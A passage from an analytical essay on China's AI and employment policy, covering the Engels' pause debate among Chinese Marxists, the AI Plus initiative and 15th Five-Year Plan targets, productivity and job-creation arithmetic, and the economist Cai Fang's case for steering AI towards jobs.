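His remarks show what a Party School lecturer can say in public, but they did not shape the State Council's guidelines on AI and employment, which came out the next day (Yicai Global, *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026).

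The economic historian Robert Allen coined the phrase "Engels' pause". His figures, which Miao cites, show that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by 12%. Zhang Yi (2026), in *人工智能浪潮下，如何避免“恩格斯停顿”？*, mistakenly credits these figures to Engels's 1845 book. The paper also credits the book with the finding that wages kept pace with productivity after the middle of the century, a period after the book was published. If hours and prices are comparable, Allen's figures mean that labour's share of output fell by 23%. In Marxist terms, a rate of surplus value of 100% in 1780 would have reached about 160% by 1840. The size of the gap is open to dispute, since the economic historian Gregory Clark's wage series shows a larger gain for workers.

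Allen's explanation also differs from Wang Song's. Li Jia and Zhang Dandan (2026), in *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？*, a series for the business outlet Caixin, write that Allen attributes the pause to scarce capital. New technology ran ahead of the investment needed to use it, so owners of capital earned high returns. As capital accumulated, each worker had more machinery and produced more, and wages eventually caught up. Private owners ran British factories before, during and after the pause, so ownership alone cannot explain why it ended.

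Wang Song's three conditions do somewhat better, because relations of production cover more than ownership. But British unions gained secure legal status only in 1871, at least two decades after wages had begun to catch up. Unequal exchange has a similar timing problem, since Britain imported slave-grown cotton throughout the years when wages stagnated. Bargaining and trade may help explain how far wages rose later. His strongest point is the widening division of labour, which is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call new tasks.

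The escape Allen describes may not happen again. Li and Zhang point out that nineteenth-century machines needed workers to run them, while more computing power can directly widen the range of tasks machines do alone. They think the outcome depends on whether firms use AI mainly to do existing tasks more cheaply or to extend what people can do.

Blaming capitalism also makes it harder to explain why automation has hurt workers in China. Qi Hao (2026), in *人工智能时代“恩格斯停顿”的形成机制*, notes that labour's share of income in the United States fell to 51.6% in 2025, five points lower than in 2000, and argues that AI there is bringing on a new Engels' pause. He expects some of the effect to spill over into China, but holds that Party leadership and the socialist system guarantee that technology serves people. The job losses that robots caused in Chinese cities are hard to reconcile with that guarantee.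 A defender could answer that many of the factories were privately owned. One could check whether ownership mattered by comparing workers in state-owned and private factories that installed the same robots.

### Does the theory change policy?

Judging by its adherents' proposals, the theory has changed the wording of policy more than its content. Zhao and Wang end a long critique of capitalist automation by recommending training and protection for displaced workers. Wang Song wants harmonious labour relations, support for innovation in small firms and global cooperation on governance. The economist Zhou Wen warned of an AI Engels' pause in *Study Times*. His remedies, as reported in *国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些* (祝, 2026), include laws on deepfakes, privacy and copyright, which have little to do with wages.

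The five-year plan's goal that pay should rise in step with productivity looks more Marxist, because it would hold the rate of surplus value constant, as in the worked example. But in the terms of standard economics, it would hold labour's share of income constant, and a labour economist could recommend it for that reason without relying on Marx.

Shorter working hours are a better candidate. Marx made a shorter working day the basic condition of freedom, and the philosopher Zhou Guoping (2026) ends *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵*, an essay for the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, with that passage. He presents it as a distant prospect, though, and does not suggest how many hours people should work now. The explicit proposal to cut statutory hours in response to AI comes from Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), whose *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* derives it from Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model.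 They add AI's capacity to learn by itself to the model, find that this increases the expected job losses, and argue that a planned reduction in hours would reduce the impact efficiently and fairly.

Yao Wei and Jiang Qian, who write from a school of Marxism, go further. According to Huxiu's *悲观者正确，乐观者前行* (2026), they start from the view that optimists and pessimists about AI both ignore social institutions. They want a "fourth sector" of public services and social work, funded by taxes, new money, donations and "time banks", to absorb people whom farms, factories and ordinary services no longer need. The programme is bold, but it is a form of Keynesian public employment.

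Miao even supports the official principle of rewarding labour, capital, technology and data according to the contribution the market assigns to each. This fits poorly with Marx's labour theory of value, in which machines and data add no new value. Chinese Marxists usually reply that creating value and being entitled to a share of it are separate matters. If so, the long dispute over whether AI creates value does not help decide how to divide the gains.

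The theory leads most directly to public ownership of the machines. Miao defends the dominance of state firms in key industries, which China already has, but none of Miao, Qi and Wang Song proposes that the state take shares in AI companies and pay the returns to the public. Something closer to that is apparently under discussion in Washington. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, writes that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has been pressing leading AI firms to discuss placing about 5% of their equity in a vehicle that the government would designate. This is a Chinese commentator's account, and it leaves open whether workers would receive any of the money.

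## The AI Plus initiative and growth to 2030

The State Council's AI Plus Opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), begin with the Marxist terms that fill the journals. The first sentence promises a leap in the productive forces and a transformation of the relations of production. The fourteen tasks that follow are nearly all about the productive forces, with very little on who should own the machines or share the income from them. The Opinions and the 15th Five-Year Plan both rest on the argument that China will have fewer workers, so each must produce more for the economy to grow. Officials expect AI to raise output per worker in many industries at once.

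### The targets and the chapters

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035, it wants China to have fully entered an intelligent economy and society, but it gives no figure for that goal.

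The Opinions cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. Under industry, firms are to use AI in design, pilot testing, production, service and operation, and farms are to get smart machinery and agricultural robots. Consumption covers AI phones, connected cars, household robots and companionship apps. The document also lists eight supporting tasks, including computing power, data, open-source software, talent and finance.

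The Opinions cover jobs under livelihoods rather than industry. They call for officials to use AI to create new jobs and improve existing ones, deploy it where labour is short or conditions are dangerous, and steer innovation resources towards areas with high potential for job creation. These provisions are the closest the Opinions come to employment-friendly development, but they include no numerical targets or deadlines. The industry tasks do not require factories to consider jobs before automating.

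The 15th Five-Year Plan devotes three chapters to the same programme. Chapter 12 covers computing power, models and data. The government will build clusters of data centres at national hubs, study whether to build ultra-large ones for AI, and let public bodies buy or rent computing services instead of owning machines. It also wants small firms to pay less for computing. Chapter 13 calls for AI Plus across the whole economy and for China to take the lead in industrial applications. One clause, in a section on digital services for daily life, is about strengthening AI's "job-creation effect". Chapter 14 covers regulation.

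The 70% and 90% targets are not among the plan's 20 headline indicators. The closest indicator is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030.

The plan covers employment and income in separate chapters from AI. In chapter 41, the government repeats its employment-first strategy and promises to assess how major policies and projects affect jobs and to survey AI's effects on employment. In chapter 42, it promises to raise labour's share of income. In the task model, that share is the proportion of tasks that people do. The measures in chapter 13 speed up the automation of old tasks, so labour's share can rise only if new tasks for people appear faster than machines take over old ones. The plan does not estimate either rate.

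### Fewer workers, more output each

Total output is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. Suppose employment falls by 0.5% a year, as an illustration. To reach the 2026 growth target of 4.5% to 5%, which Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* describes as the lowest since the 1990s, output per worker has to grow by 5.0% to 5.5%:

1.045 / 0.995 = 1.050, and 1.05 / 0.995 = 1.055

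According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), output grew by 5.0% in 2025 and output per worker by 6.1%, which implies that the average number of workers fell by about 1%. If employment kept falling at that rate, meeting the same growth target would require output per worker to rise by 5.6% to 6.1% a year. China had 725 million people in work at the end of 2025. By the end of 2030, it would have about 18 million fewer if employment fell by 0.5% a year, and about 36 million fewer if it fell by 1%.

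The planners have accepted that the number of workers will fall. The plan's indicators call for output per worker to grow faster than GDP, which is possible only if there are fewer workers, and for urban unemployment to stay below 5.5%. Both can be met as long as the number of people who want work falls at least as fast as the number of jobs, and Gulf Times reports that about 300 million people will retire within a decade. This is the scarcity argument from Dongguan applied nationally, and it has the same weakness, because the people who lose jobs may not be the ones employers need.

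Economists split growth in output per worker into two parts. Workers produce more when they have more machines, buildings and software, and also when firms get more out of the same labour and capital. Growth of the latter kind is called total factor productivity, or TFP:

growth of output per worker = α × growth of capital per worker + growth of TFP

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital. If α is 0.4 and capital per worker grows by 6% a year, capital contributes 2.4 percentage points, and TFP has to supply 2.6 to 3.1 points to reach the 5.0% to 5.5% above. If capital per worker grows by only 4%, TFP has to supply 3.4 to 3.9 points. The two capital growth rates are illustrative, but investment has become harder to rely on. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), an English version of the annual plan report, says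 manufacturing investment rose just 0.6% in 2025.

### New quality productive forces

The idea of "new quality productive forces" addresses this problem. Xi Jinping used the phrase in September 2023 on a visit to Heilongjiang, a north-eastern province of old heavy industry, according to Brookings' *Unleashing new quality productive forces*. It had little content until 31 January 2024, when Xi explained it to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. Xi (2024), in *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*, defined it as an advanced form of productivity, led by innovation, that breaks with the old pattern of growth. It comes from technological breakthroughs, new ways of combining labour and capital, and the upgrading of industry. *Xi's big idea* (2024), a note on the same meeting by the consultancy Trivium China, quotes him as calling a substantial improvement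 in TFP the "core sign" of success.

The Marxist term "new quality productive forces" thus has a measure from standard growth theory, total factor productivity (TFP). The economist Yao Yang equates the two in an article translated in Pekingnology's *Yao Yang says "new quality productive forces" means improving total factor productivity*. His reading is easier to test but narrower than what Xi said. In the same speech, Xi complained that China still depended on others for core technologies and called for secure supply chains under Chinese control. A firm that buys a worse or more expensive Chinese chip for security lowers its TFP, at least for some years. Xi also complained that some officials return to inefficient expansion as soon as they meet difficulties. The TFP reading fits this complaint well, because a half-empty industrial park adds capital without adding much output.

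TFP is an imperfect measure of technological progress. Economists calculate it as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain, so it also reflects how fully factories are used. If orders fall and machines sit idle, measured TFP falls even though the technology has not changed.

AI can raise TFP only where firms use it. As a rough illustration, suppose AI can cut costs by a quarter on tasks that make up 20% of the economy's costs. If every firm adopted it, the economy would save 5% of its costs, which would add about one percentage point to growth each year for five years. If 30% of firms did, the gain would be 0.3 points a year. More capable systems would raise the savings, and new products could add further growth, but the gain would still scale with adoption.

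The AI industry is too small to drive growth in the way that adoption across the economy could. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reports that the industry has more than 6,600 firms. Its 1.2 trillion yuan is equivalent to less than 0.9% of China's 2025 GDP, and even this overstates its share, because the figure counts sales rather than value added. The State Council also thinks China is well placed to spread AI because it has plentiful data, a complete range of industries and many places to try the technology out. An adoption target is therefore a reasonable choice for a government that wants growth, though it doesn't measure how much each adopter gains.

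### State money, free models and vouchers

The Five-Year Plan lists a state venture capital fund, a national mergers and acquisitions fund, bigger tax deductions for research and more public purchasing of Chinese technology. The AI Plus Opinions add "patient capital", meaning money that can wait years for a return, and call for better rules on how state investors in AI judge their investments, share the risk and exit.

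The largest sums so far have gone to machinery and household goods in general. In 2025 the central government spent 200 billion yuan on subsidies for equipment upgrades. The National Development and Reform Commission says these led to over 1 trillion yuan of investment and helped raise equipment spending by 11.8%. The scheme resembles Dongguan's on a much larger scale and raises the same doubt, since some firms would have bought the machines without help. Chinese factories produced 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 28%. *Made in China 2025* had aimed for 100,000 a year by 2020.

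Developers of open-source models let anyone download and adapt them, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. A factory using one pays for computing and for engineers to fit the model to its machines, but not for the model itself. The State Council encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and staff promotions. A firm that gives its model away needs other income, which is partly why state funds and public purchasing matter. If every maker of phone cases can use the same free model, none of them keeps a cost advantage for long.

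For factories there is a separate plan, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other agencies drew up in December 2025. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) has these goals for 2027:

- deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
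- 500 typical applications for other firms to copy
- 1,000 benchmark companies

Leading companies and state-owned enterprises under the central government are to go first and open their plants for AI testing. Local governments may hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which pay part of a firm's bill for computing or model use. Benchmark production lines are to be set up for humanoid robots.

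All of these goals are counts, so an industrial agent would help meet the target of 1,000 even if it saved a factory nothing. Dongguan's 2014 plan had a target for output per worker, so anyone could check whether the robots had raised productivity.

Much of the work under the AI Plus initiative goes into making it cheaper for companies to try AI for the first time. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), China has more than 30 national pilot bases, where companies test AI applications and turn what works into standards. One in Jinan, run by the industrial internet company Inspur Yunzhou, specialises in industrial software and plans 20 demonstration projects. Small firms stand to gain the most, because testing a system costs them about as much as it costs a conglomerate. The government also continues to publish plans for single industries. People's Daily's *China looks to AI to sharpen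 software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reports that MIIT published one for software in September 2026, with a first set of goals for 2028.

Cities then write their own versions of the national plan. Chongqing, a south-western city of over 30 million people, issued its *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, 2026) on 31 July. The plan copies the national target of 90% adoption by 2030. It also sets targets of a 250 billion yuan core AI industry, an increase in AI companies from 392 to 1,000, and five times as much computing capacity, or about 38% growth a year. The city proposes computing vouchers, "token vouchers" for the units of text that models process, loans secured against algorithms, and free desks for "one-person companies", whose founders use AI in place of staff.

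Chongqing's plan has a table of 13 indicators, none of which counts jobs. The only two binding indicators concern illegal or substandard content in training data and model output. Elsewhere in the plan, the city does promise training, new kinds of work in data engineering, and a system to predict unemployment risks. But a district official who wants to do well under the plan will look for AI companies, datasets and applications.

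### Adoption so far

Two official figures for AI adoption from the same week in December 2026 differ widely. Xinhua, citing the NDRC, gives an overall penetration rate of more than 80% in key industries. Global Times quotes Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department, as saying that over 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI. Neither report explains what counts as adoption.

The gap may arise because the NDRC counts an industry or company as soon as AI appears anywhere in it, or because it looks mainly at leading firms and at sectors such as finance and telecoms. Wei's figure is more useful for estimating growth because it refers to a known group of companies, though even in that group a plant with a single camera that checks for scratches could count as an adopter. If his 30% is right, most of the possible gain in manufacturing is still to come.

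The State Council's own target is for the spread of devices and agents, and nobody seems to have published a baseline for it. Chongqing's table has a dash for this indicator's 2025 value. The city plans to set up statistics for the intelligent economy along national lines, so the target predates the statistics needed to measure it.

If the 70 per cent target for 2027 refers to people, it means about 980 million of them. Global Times reports shipments of over 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026. At 200 million a year, reaching 980 million people would take nearly five years, even if nobody bought a replacement. New devices alone would therefore not meet the target by 2027, but it could be easy to meet if officials count everyone who uses an AI app on an ordinary phone. The phrase "devices and agents" allows either count, and the result will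 depend heavily on which one the statisticians choose.

### Six to ten million jobs

Officials' most specific evidence for the job-creation effect is a count of occupations. Xinhua's *China Seeks to Cushion AI Impact on Jobs, Build Talent Strength* (2026) reports that MOHRSS recognised 72 new occupations in five years, more than 20 of them tied to AI, and that each should provide 300,000 to 500,000 jobs "in its early stages". Multiplying the two gives

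20 × 300,000 = 6 million, and 20 × 500,000 = 10 million

The new occupations would account for between 0.8% and 1.4% of employment in China. That is about as many people as the fall in employment in 2025 alone, which was between seven and eight million based on the Bureau's productivity figures. If AI eliminated more than one job in seventy, the new occupations alone could not make up for the loss, even at the top of the range.

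The estimate is doubtful because it comes without a method or a date, and because it counts new jobs without subtracting the ones lost. Xinhua's example is Zhang Chao, a former car-leasing manager who now remotely supervises robotaxis in Beijing. If one such operator watched three cars that each used to have a driver, the estimate would include one new job, even though there would be two fewer people working in taxis.

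If the same range holds for all 72 occupations, they account for 22 to 36 million jobs. The government counted 62.4 million new urban jobs in the five years to 2025, so the newly recognised occupations would equal between a third and more than half of that total. This seems too many for jobs that did not exist before, and it is more plausible that many of these people were already doing the work when the ministry named it. Official recognition brings useful training standards and certificates, but it does not create jobs.

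The same Xinhua article also cites, for comparison, the World Economic Forum, which surveys large employers and expects AI and data processing to create about 11 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 9 million. China has about a fifth of the world's workers, but the ministry's range would give it between half and nine-tenths of the jobs created. The two forecasts cover different occupations and years and cannot both be taken at face value. The Forum's net gain of two million jobs worldwide is small enough that a modest error in either of its figures could turn it into a loss.

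None of this shows that AI will reduce employment. New occupations are probably the smaller part of the job-creation effect. If AI makes goods and services cheaper, people may buy more of them, and companies will then need more workers in existing occupations. China's human resources minister, Wang Xiaoping, has said that the government will actively use AI to create jobs, including for the year's graduates. In the same Gulf Times report, Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, said that automation is pushing wages down and will keep raising youth unemployment. Which of them is right depends a good deal on whether people buy the extra output that AI makes possible.

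### Strong supply, weak demand

Consumer prices did not rise in 2025, and factory prices fell by 2.6%. Industrial firms used 74.4% of their capacity. Retail sales grew by 3.7%, while the output of larger industrial companies grew by 5.9%. Much of the difference went abroad, and net exports supplied 1.6 of the year's 5.0 percentage points of economic growth. The opening chapter of the Five-Year Plan lists insufficient demand and the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand among the country's difficulties.

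Critics can fairly ask why the government of a country that already produces more than it can sell should try so hard to produce more. In a market that is not growing, rivals soon copy any company that cuts its costs with AI, as the phone-case makers did in the Marxist example, and the industry then sells about as much as before, at a lower price and with fewer workers. Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution" (内卷), and the National Development and Reform Commission names electric vehicles, solar equipment and batteries as the sectors where it is worst.

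Local plans may lead to overcapacity in new sectors. Chongqing's plan names 14 districts and development zones that should build clusters for robots and other AI with a physical body. China already has more than 400 models of humanoid robot, according to Wei. If other cities plan on the same scale, humanoid robots could be overproduced, as solar panels were.

A fall in labour's share of income makes the shortage of buyers worse, because wage earners usually spend more of their income than owners do. In the earlier example, output is 100 and automation cuts labour's share from 0.50 to 0.45. If households spend 70% of wages and 30% of profits, consumption falls from 50 to 48. Output would have to grow by about 4% to bring consumption back to 50, and somebody would have to buy the extra output in the meantime.

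The official reply, in the plan's fifth part, is that new demand should guide new supply and new supply should create new demand. The second half resembles Jean-Baptiste Say's nineteenth-century idea that production creates its own market, but the planners' version is more modest. They think people hold back on spending partly because shops don't offer what they want, and that AI phones, household robots and better care for the old would bring out spending that cheaper versions of existing goods do not. This is why consumption is one of the six fields of AI Plus.

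Electric and other new-energy vehicles are the best evidence for this view, but also a reason for caution. Sales rose by 28.2% in 2025, to 16.5 million, so a new product can draw buyers. Yet the industry has one of the country's worst price wars. Total retail sales also grew slowly, so some of the money spent on the vehicles must have come out of spending on something else.

The government also acts on demand and prices directly. In 2025 it spent 300 billion yuan on trade-in subsidies for cars, appliances and other goods, and reported 2.6 trillion yuan of sales under the scheme. The plan proposes to curb price wars through capacity monitoring, limits on new capacity, "price governance" and self-discipline by industry associations. There are some results. Manufacturers' profits rose by 5.0% in 2025, and the National Development and Reform Commission reports that the slump in polysilicon and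 lithium carbonate prices has reversed. However, profits across industry as a whole rose by 0.6%. Limits on capacity also do not give households more money to spend.

The plan's income targets are weaker than the text around them. Chapter 42 promises to raise households' share of national income, but the headline indicator only requires disposable income per person to grow in step with GDP. Since the population is shrinking by about 0.2% a year, total household income would then grow slightly more slowly than the economy, and households' share would fall a little. The other income goal, tying pay to productivity, would only hold labour's share steady. The plan sets a numerical target for research spending, growth of more than 7% a year, but promises only a "marked" rise in the share of income that goes to consumption. If incomes do no better than their targets, that rise has to come from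 people saving less, which depends on pensions, health insurance and unemployment cover that make them feel safe enough to do so.

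## Cai Fang's case for steering AI towards jobs

China's planners expect AI to make up for the jobs it takes by bringing new goods, new buyers and new occupations. The labour economist Cai Fang thinks this will happen only if the state arranges it. Cai was a vice-president of CASS, with the rank of vice-minister, and his work on the Lewis turning point supplied much of the argument that robots were only filling gaps in the workforce. He sets out his newer theory in the book *New Trends in China's Employment*, whose introduction appeared in English as *Cai Fang: theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (Cai 2026). He makes his proposals in a front-page article for *Study Times* of 19 June 2026, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated as *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Cai 2026).

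Other advisers mostly accept that some people will lose their jobs to AI. They disagree over whether the government can choose the kind of AI that firms use, or should let firms choose and help those who are worse off as a result.

### Two phases

In Cai's first phase, which he thinks has begun, AI removes jobs that need less human capital (the skills and knowledge people acquire) and creates jobs that need more. For example, a call centre dismisses its clerks and hires a few people who can train and check its software. Cai thinks that in essence higher human capital has replaced lower, although a machine appears to have replaced a person. The number of new jobs then depends on how fast people learn, so the remedy is education. Up to this point, his theory matches the official diagnosis of a structural employment problem, which AI makes worse.

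In the second phase, AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and, through agents and robots, tends to replace every job. How good an accountant is no longer matters, for example, because employers don't need accountants at all. Training can no longer protect anyone, and Cai already sees early signs of this.

He may overstate the end point. As long as computing power is scarce, firms will use it where its advantage over people is greatest and may still hire people for other work, even if machines could do everything better. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on, so this objection doesn't weaken most of his argument for social protection.

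The first phase hurts the young and the old most. In a paper on ageing, *中国人口老龄化与结构性就业矛盾转换* (Cai 2025), he describes the match between workers and jobs as an inverted U across age, low in youth, highest in middle age and lower again later. The age distribution of China's workforce now resembles an upright U, with many people at the young and old ends, where matching is hardest. AI now takes over beginners' tasks, and older workers struggle to learn the new tools. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Skills and creativity at a premium in era of AI* (2026), Cai called AI an "amplifier" of the existing mismatch.

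A finding by Zhang Dandan, the Peking University economist who studied temporary factory workers, does not fit easily with the idea that AI is amplifying the mismatch between people's education and their jobs. In *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, Zhang and Li (2025) report that this mismatch is getting worse in the job market as a whole but improving in the occupations most exposed to AI, where it should worsen first if AI were amplifying it. A hiring freeze could explain this. When firms stop hiring inexperienced graduates, the people still in the occupation fit it better on average, and the graduates are not counted in the figure. Zhang describes such a freeze in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026).

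### Why the gains do not trickle down

Cai argues that the benefits of AI will not reach workers automatically. In the journal paper *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (Cai 2025), he lists three steps that must all happen. AI has to raise productivity, higher productivity has to raise household incomes, and higher incomes have to become demand for new goods and services that people work to supply. The second step fails if the gains go mainly to the owners of a few dominant companies, and the third fails if families save the extra money because they fear illness or old age.

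In a paper on social security, *人工智能时代的社会保障* (Cai 2025), Cai argues that nobody in the AI industry has a reason to repair the chain. Governments subsidise AI to get ahead of other governments, investors want high returns, developers think their survival is at stake, and the firms that buy the systems want fewer staff. Any of them that paused would fall behind. Each acts sensibly, but together they may produce a result that none of them chose.

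His third reason revises his earlier account of robots. Economists have long held that firms look for machines that save whatever is scarce, which is why Dongguan's factories automated when migrant workers became expensive. Cai now argues that AI weakens the link between scarcity and automation, so firms may keep replacing people out of habit even where workers are plentiful. The evidence is mixed. Stephen G. mentions a Chinese clothing maker who leaves his automated line idle because it is too expensive to start up and his experienced workers make better clothes.

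Cai also relies on prices later in the same paper. He expects richer governments to provide more public services, which should lower the wages workers need and give firms less reason to replace them. If cheap labour discourages automation, scarcity still matters. As evidence, he compares 118 countries and regions and finds that as income rises, government spending takes up a larger share of the economy and household consumption a smaller one. But rich countries also have the highest wages, so the comparison does not show that public services make labour cheap.

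### What the firm gains and what society gains

Cai argues in the *Study Times* article that jobs are lost because a firm earns an immediate return when it replaces workers, while the returns from creating jobs go to society and often take years.

Suppose a worker earns 40,000 yuan a year and her output is worth the same amount. One AI system can do her job, and another, at the same price, would help her produce 30,000 yuan more a year. The firm would gain 40,000 a year from the first and 30,000 from the second, so it replaces her. While she is out of work, society gains nothing from the replacement, because the firm is 40,000 better off and she is 40,000 worse off. The second system would have added 30,000 a year from the start. A subsidy of a little over 10,000 a year for the second system, or a penalty of the same size on the first, would lead the firm to choose the second system instead.

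On the same numbers, steering would sometimes be a mistake. Once she finds another job in which she produces 40,000 a year, the economy gains 40,000 a year because it has both the machine's output and hers. Over five years, replacing her is better for society than helping her if she finds such a job within 15 months. If she produces only 20,000 a year in her new job, replacing her is worse however soon she finds it.

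Zhang told Caixin that many workers who lost their jobs in small-scale layoffs soon found new ones, which supports leaving firms alone. But Giuntella and colleagues had earlier found higher unemployment among workers exposed to robots, even though the economy was growing fast over the six years they studied. The quality of the new jobs matters as much as how quickly workers find them.

Justin Yifu Lin, dean of Peking University's Institute of New Structural Economics, is more confident. In Peking University's *Justin Yifu Lin* (2026), he expects AI-driven development to bring more jobs than AI replaces. His main example is the car industry, where China followed others in petrol engines and now leads in electric vehicles. This example shows that a country can win a market with a new technology, but it is weak evidence on total employment, since sales of other goods may fall.

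In the social security paper, Cai takes the official figure for new urban jobs as job creation, subtracts the yearly change in urban employment, and treats the difference as job destruction. By this measure, China destroyed no urban jobs between 2000 and 2012, but between 2012 and 2024 it created 167 million and destroyed 53 million. He concludes that a period in which destruction dominates is bound to come.

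The long lockdowns of 2022 make the trend less clear. The gap for that year alone is about 20 million, or 38% of the total. Cai warns that the official methods have changed and that his numbers are reliable only for the general direction, but the lockdowns affect the direction too.

Jia and Du (2024), two of Cai's colleagues at CASS, were less worried. In *人工智能对劳动力市场的影响*, they used a survey of urban workers and found that professionals were the most exposed to AI and factory workers much less so. They thought AI was unlikely to have a marked effect on China's total employment in the short run. By June 2026 Cai was predicting that the next wave, combining AI and robots, would displace manual workers on a large scale. If he is right, factory jobs will keep China's exposure low only for a time.

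### The reverse Kuznets process

The American economist Simon Kuznets thought that workers normally move from less productive to more productive sectors as an economy develops. This shift is unfinished in China. According to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy, farming employed 22% of the workforce in 2025, at about a third of the average output per worker, which implies that other workers produced about 1.19 times the average. If 1% of all workers left farming and became as productive as the rest, output per worker across the economy would rise by about 0.85%. The shift to more productive sectors is slowing, and Cai worries about workers moving the other way, such as a machinist who becomes a courier. He calls this the "reverse Kuznets process".

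Imagine 60 people in factories who each produce 20 units and 40 in services who each produce 10. What happens when ten of them move from factories to services depends on why they move:

| Case | Factories | Services | Total output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 × 20 | 40 × 10 | 1,600 | 16 |
| Ten workers move | 50 × 20 | 50 × 10 | 1,500 | 15 |
| Ten move, factory output per worker rises 10% | 50 × 22 | 50 × 10 | 1,600 | 16 |
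| Ten move, factory output per worker rises 20% | 50 × 24 | 50 × 10 | 1,700 | 17 |
| As above, but services find no extra customers | 50 × 24 | 50 × 8 | 1,600 | 16 |

With no other change, the move lowers the average from 16 to 15. A 10% rise in factory productivity brings it back to 16. In the fourth case, AI lets 50 people make everything that 60 used to make, so factory output per worker rises by 20% and the average rises to 17. Overall productivity can therefore rise, although Cai writes that the process lowers it. The country is richer, but the ten who moved now produce half as much as before and will probably earn much less.

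The last case is the most worrying for China. If ten laid-off machinists join forty couriers and the number of parcels stays the same, each courier delivers fewer, and AI adds nothing to total output. Competition for the same work also pushes down the couriers' pay. In his book, Cai links the reverse Kuznets process to unstable work, too few hours and excessive competition among workers.

National figures are consistent with the process but do not prove it. According to Cai, employment in Chinese organisations grew by 52.4% between the economic censuses of 2008 and 2023, while manufacturing employment fell by 0.5%. Industrial companies' assets per worker rose from 394,000 to 1.76 million yuan, not adjusted for inflation. Services employed 48.8% of all workers in 2024, up from 31.4% in 2005. But service workers include software engineers and surgeons as well as couriers, and many of the new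 ones came from farms, as in the normal Kuznets process. Only data that follow the same people from job to job could show how many moved to less productive work instead.

### Why low-productivity jobs may be the right ones

Cai also hopes services will provide new jobs. He draws on William Baumol, an American economist who observed that a string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. Suppose a carer looks after five old people and earns 10 units, so each pays 2. If factory productivity and wages then double, the carer's wage must also double, to 20, or carers would leave for the factories. The factory's labour cost per item stays the same, but the carer still looks after five people, so each now has to pay 4.

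Economists call this rise in price Baumol's cost disease. It need not put anyone out of work, because wages rise too. If a factory worker's wage doubles from 10 to 20 and the price of care also doubles, she still spends a fifth of her wage on care for one parent. People also tend to want more care, teaching and live music as they grow richer. Low productivity in these services partly reflects how it is measured, since a carer with three patients instead of five appears less productive but may give much better care.

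Care can therefore keep employing people as factories need fewer workers, as long as most households share in the gains. If the owners of the machines keep nearly all of those gains, fewer people can pay for care.

Cai has become more ambitious about these jobs. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (Cai 2024), he listed them as one of five destinations for displaced workers and warned that their number could not grow without limit. In the 2025 journal paper, he wanted the state to turn the reverse Kuznets process into a "Baumol process", in which the government would share out the productivity gains so that displaced workers could take jobs that society needs and earn more than their output alone would justify. He would also widen the definition of employment. In 2024 he gave the example of an unpublished writer, whom society could count as employed and pay if it could afford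 to. In the book, he adds bookshops to the places worth preserving.

Lu Ming, an economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also looks to services for jobs, but he expects the market to create them. At a Peking University seminar in June 2024, which the newsletter Geopolitechs transcribed, he said that new technology mainly replaces particular posts, not an industry's whole workforce. If delivery becomes more efficient, people who used to cook at home order more meals, and the industry hires more. Lu is probably right about the number of jobs in cases like this one, but meal delivery is the sort of informal, poorly paid work that worries Cai, so they could still disagree about whether the outcome is acceptable.

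The cost of Cai's approach depends mostly on who qualifies. In the table's fourth case, AI adds 100 units of output. If pay is half of output, pay for the ten people who move falls from 10 to 5, and making up the difference costs 50, half of the gain. But 40 people already do the same work for 5, and they would fairly ask for the same pay. Raising all 50 people to 10 costs 250, two and a half times the gain. Output per factory worker would have to rise by 35%, to 27, for the gain to cover that, and the government would have to tax away the whole gain.

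### Aligning AI with employment

Cai borrows the word "alignment" from AI research, where it means making a system do what people intend. He traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interrupt a machine had better be sure of the purpose they give it. For Cai, that purpose is the employment-first strategy, and both the software and the developers, investors and firms that use AI must follow it.

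Cai argues that replacing people is only one way to raise productivity. If ten people in a factory make 100 items, each produces 10 on average. The factory can raise that to 12.5 by making 100 items with eight people or 125 items with all ten. The second option keeps everyone in work, but the firm has to sell 25 more items, which is hard in China, where factory prices are falling. He therefore also points to uses of AI that mainly serve purposes other than productivity, such as child development, health care and environmental protection.

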